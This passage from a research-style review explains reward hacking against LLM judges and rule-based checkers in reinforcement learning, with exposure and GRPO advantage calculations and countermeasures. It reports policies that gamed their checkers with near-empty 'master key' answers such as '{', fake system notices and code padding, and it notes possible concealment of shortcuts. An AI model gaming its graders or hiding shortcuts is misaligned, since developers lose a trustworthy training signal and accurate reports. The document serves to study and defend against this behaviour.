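For a lone colon, r is zero, so only f, the judge's own false positive rate, remains. The fine-tuned judge that a policy later exploited was part of a hybrid like this. Huang and colleagues therefore advise using rules alone where the rules recognize nearly all correct answers, and adding a discriminative model where they don't.

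Developers could also write a rule that rejects known master keys before they reach the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their training runs with one pattern blocked this way, and in every run the policy exploited a different pattern. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited the first time, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 training steps later than before.

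A broader check can work better than a ban on particular strings. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed an LLM judge, which accepted the outputs. Adding a task-independent style check stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments. Those outputs were long, so the same check might not catch an answer that is only a colon.

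Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gives the best evidence from actual training runs that retraining the judge helps. A judge retrained to resist inputs known to fool it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. The retrained judges still accepted some newly found inputs, at rates from 8.75% to 31%.

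## When a policy learns to exploit the flaw

Huang and colleagues trained the same policy against two closely related judges, and the policy exploited only the judge that graded ordinary answers more accurately. A false positive rate doesn't measure how often a policy submits the worthless response, and training can't reinforce a response the policy never produces.

### The more accurate judge failed

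The less accurate judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an ordinary reasoning model. The more accurate one was the version of it that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for grading. In both runs, the policy started as Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was part of a hybrid verifier. GPT-4o again graded samples of the policy's responses as an independent check.

With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with it, and they fell steeply toward the end of the run. The policy had begun to submit single characters, such as "{", and long stretches of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the result of training with rules alone. In the run with the ordinary judge, which produced the 2.3-point gain described earlier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's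 scores.

The judges' false positive rates would not have predicted that the policy would learn to submit gibberish to the fine-tuned judge. That judge accepted gibberish 10.6% of the time and symbols 29.5% of the time, while the ordinary judge accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time and symbols 23.6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the ordinary judge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting model exploited the fine-tuned judge. Part of the reason may be that some individual strings fool the fine-tuned judge more often. When Lyu and colleagues tested both judges on "{" alone, the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the ordinary judge on 13%.

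### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues proposed a measure that combines the policy's habits with the judge's errors. Suppose the policy produces a pattern with probability p, called its propensity, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability f, its false positive rate. If the policy writes N responses per training step, the pattern earns on average

exposure = N · p · f

rewarded responses per step. In their runs N was 256. A pattern with a propensity of 4% that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6.1. A pattern with a propensity of 0.3% has an exposure of only about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The judge is easier to fool with the rarer pattern, but the policy has far fewer chances to learn it.

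To test the idea, the researchers needed policies that produced such patterns often enough to measure. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses from their base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of the 14 families of worthless answers. They therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some with worthless strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every family received each share once. This varied the policies' propensity to produce each family independently of the judges' false positive rates.

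They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs without planted strings. They counted a run as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers from one family had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two.

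No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached that mark in the main runs. The first example above is well over this level, while the second is well under it. But 1.92 can't serve as a safety limit, because it was observed in runs of only 300 steps. The time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The researchers' fitted curve, extended to an exposure of 0.7, gives about 410 steps, so a policy might exploit a pattern in a longer run that it did not exploit in these.

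Six further runs separated the two factors more sharply. The researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that one had higher exposure while the other had either higher propensity or a higher false positive rate. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure. The table shows two of these runs.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity (%) | False positive rate (%) | Exposure | Exploitation began |
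|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | bare claim that a proof exists | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | never |

The false positive rate alone still helps predict which patterns a policy will exploit. In the study's 24 core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. A tester who can audit only the judge will therefore learn a good deal about which patterns are dangerous, but much less about which one a particular policy will exploit first.

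Measuring propensity takes little extra work. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates. Knowing what to look for is harder, because their detectors recognize only the 14 families.

The planted strings are also the study's main limitation. They replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. The study predicts which known pattern a policy will exploit once it produces such patterns, but it does not show how often policies start producing them on their own. It also covers only one small policy, trained on math problems with whole-number answers.

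A policy can start exploiting the flaw without anyone planting the behavior first. This happened in the runs by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, though neither team reports how often its starting policy produced the behavior. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning data can also accidentally make a model more likely to hack. In another study they cite, six models were fine-tuned on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, and two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

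### Why hard questions matter

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues also compared 12 matched pairs of runs, where each pair shared a judge and starting policy but one run used hard problems and the other used easy ones. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take over.

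The explanation lies in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Huang and colleagues also used. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, and GRPO scores each response against the others in its group. This score, the advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / s

where r is the response's own reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage plays the same part in the update as the normalized reward does in REINFORCE.

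Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight. The mean reward is then q. The squared differences from the mean add up to 8q(1 − q), and dividing by seven, as the sample standard deviation requires, gives s = √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response has r = 1, so its advantage is

A = (1 − q)/s = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

At q = 0.2 this is about 1.9, and at q = 0.65 it is about 0.7. These values of q are close to the acceptance rates early in the runs, when the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. When the policy can rarely solve a problem, an accepted "{" may be the only rewarded response in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, several correct solutions are rewarded too, so the update reinforces "{" less.

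Rejected responses matter too, since each has an advantage of −q/s. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

f(1 − q)/s − (1 − f)q/s = (f − q)/s

A pattern therefore becomes more common only if the judge accepts it at a higher rate (f) than the policy's other responses (q). With f = 0.6, the pattern gains at q = 0.2 and loses slightly at q = 0.65. Hard training questions lower q, so they can let a pattern take over that would otherwise die out.

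The formula also helps explain why one exploit can replace another. Once "{" fills most of each group, q rises toward the judge's acceptance rate for "{", and only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. Exposure predicts the first exploit but not the later ones. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300, even though its starting exposure was only 1.46.

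The effect of difficulty itself remains somewhat uncertain because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources. The gap in acceptance rates persisted among problems from a single source, but the researchers did not train policies on a single-source set.

### What happens when one pattern is blocked

Exposure also predicted the outcome in three of the four runs that Lyu and colleagues repeated with one pattern blocked. In two of these, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, but the policy had already been exploiting a different pattern and continued to do so. In the third, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, and the policy switched to the one with the next-highest exposure.

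The prediction failed in the fourth run. A fake system notice ranked first by exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, close to the 26% acceptance rate for the policy's responses overall. The notice's average advantage was therefore close to zero, and it never spread. The policy instead exploited a false claim of authority that ranked third by exposure. So a developer who blocks strings according to how often the judge accepts them may block one that the policy was not going to use.

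### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Every checker makes mistakes, and many do little damage. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. A wrong response then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so the average benefit of being correct is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

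If both rates are 20%, J is 0.6. The policy still earns more by solving problems, and no wording or format gives it a better chance of a false YES. In theory, the policy learns more slowly while J is positive, learns nothing at zero and collapses below zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

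A master key is a different kind of error because the policy can trigger it at will. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the program. In some runs, it accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Both models in the table solved roughly 20% of the problems at the start of training. The figures show the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training.

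| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two words led to different behavior. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly sound solution. Once nearly every response contained the word, all of them earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stalled. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code that they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number. Training reinforced this habit, which got in the way of solving the problem, and performance collapsed.

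Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. The outcome depended on how common a phrase was at the start and whether it tended to appear in correct solutions. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of early responses and was associated with wrong answers. Rewarding it produced a model that repeated its instructions and scored 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The policy never learned to use it and reached 89%, about as high as with a perfect checker.

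Two other results support the idea behind exposure. A fine-tuned chat model never wrote "python" during training, and the flaw did not harm it. The base models also did not exploit the flaw when the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time. This fits the formula for average advantage, since a policy that can get a higher reward by solving the problem is unlikely to drift toward a trigger that works half the time.

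A policy can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem, but a response that consists only of "Thought process:" contains no solution. A near-empty answer is therefore closer to "python" than to "Certainly", and a policy that learns to rely on a master key is more likely to collapse than to plateau. This happened in the run where "Thought Process:" replaced almost every answer.

Occasional access to a perfect checker helped less when the policy learned to exploit the flaw. Using one every tenth step undid most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step, which would defeat much of the purpose of using a cheaper judge.

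### Flaws that work on one question or on many

A checker can accept the same wrong answer every time without teaching the policy anything it can use on other tasks. In Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the checkers were sets of tests for short Python programs. One group of policies trained with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about a hundred newer tests per task. The original, weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75.

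About half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined contained real bugs, so the tests did make errors even though the gap was small. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share did not grow during training. A likely reason is that each program passed the tests for only one task. A lone colon, by contrast, can earn reward on thousands of questions, and each reward makes the same response more likely on the others. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so a larger model might still find a more general exploit.

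An exploit can be long and still work across many tasks. The agent described in *Gaia2* learned to fool an LLM judge with code on search tasks, where the policy reads a simulated user's emails and calendar and then sends one message with the answer. In one example, it had to name the contact who appeared in the most calendar events. It sent a long tangle of template code that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. The checker examines only the final message on these tasks, so a single trick could work on all of them. The paper does not report how many runs developed the exploit.

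A policy can also exploit a checker that isn't a language model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule for which trains travel east. One program checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of those trains passed as well as a rule did. A second program also renamed the trains, which made such lists fail. The researchers trained two identical models, one with each program, and only the model with the weaker check learned to list the trains.

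Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar split on a task where models had to explain access-control decisions. One checker tested whether the cited reasons were sufficient but ignored irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the checker's score reached 0.940. Random errors only weakened learning. An LLM judge did no harm in the same experiments, so a policy does not exploit every judge.

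### Reward hacking without intent

Ordinary reinforcement of sampled responses is enough to explain the master-key results. They don't require the policy to have understood the judge's weakness or set out to deceive it, though the term "reward hacking" can suggest this. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, two measured frequencies were enough to predict the first exploit, without any assumption about what the policy knew or wanted.

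Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed this process mathematically. Suppose the judge accepts a share p of all responses, and a share h of the accepted ones are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct responses is only p(1 − h). If p rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while h rises from 0.1 to 0.95, the reward triples and the share of correct responses falls from 27% to 4.5%. They proved that ordinary gradient ascent on the reward produces such a decline whenever, at some point in training,

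p · (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the loss as accepted responses shift from correct to wrong, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance overall. The process can reinforce itself because wrong responses contribute more to the update as their share grows. It can also reverse if learning to solve problems makes the exploits less likely.

This shows that a policy can exploit the flaw without intent, though intent may sometimes be present. Helff and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from low to high increased its shortcuts from 0 to 84, so a capable model may also arrive at a shortcut while reasoning about a task. Some models wrote their lists of trains in the form of a rule, which the researchers interpret as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the weaker check also accepted plain lists,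 so the rule format alone is weak evidence of concealment.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no one can tell from the training record alone whether accepted responses are wrong, because the prompts, responses and verdicts would be the same if every accepted response were correct. Detecting the problem requires outside information about correctness. Huang and colleagues got it from GPT-4o, and Lyu and colleagues got it from a rule-based checker that played no part in the reward. For near-empty answers, a person can also provide it by reading a sample of the responses.
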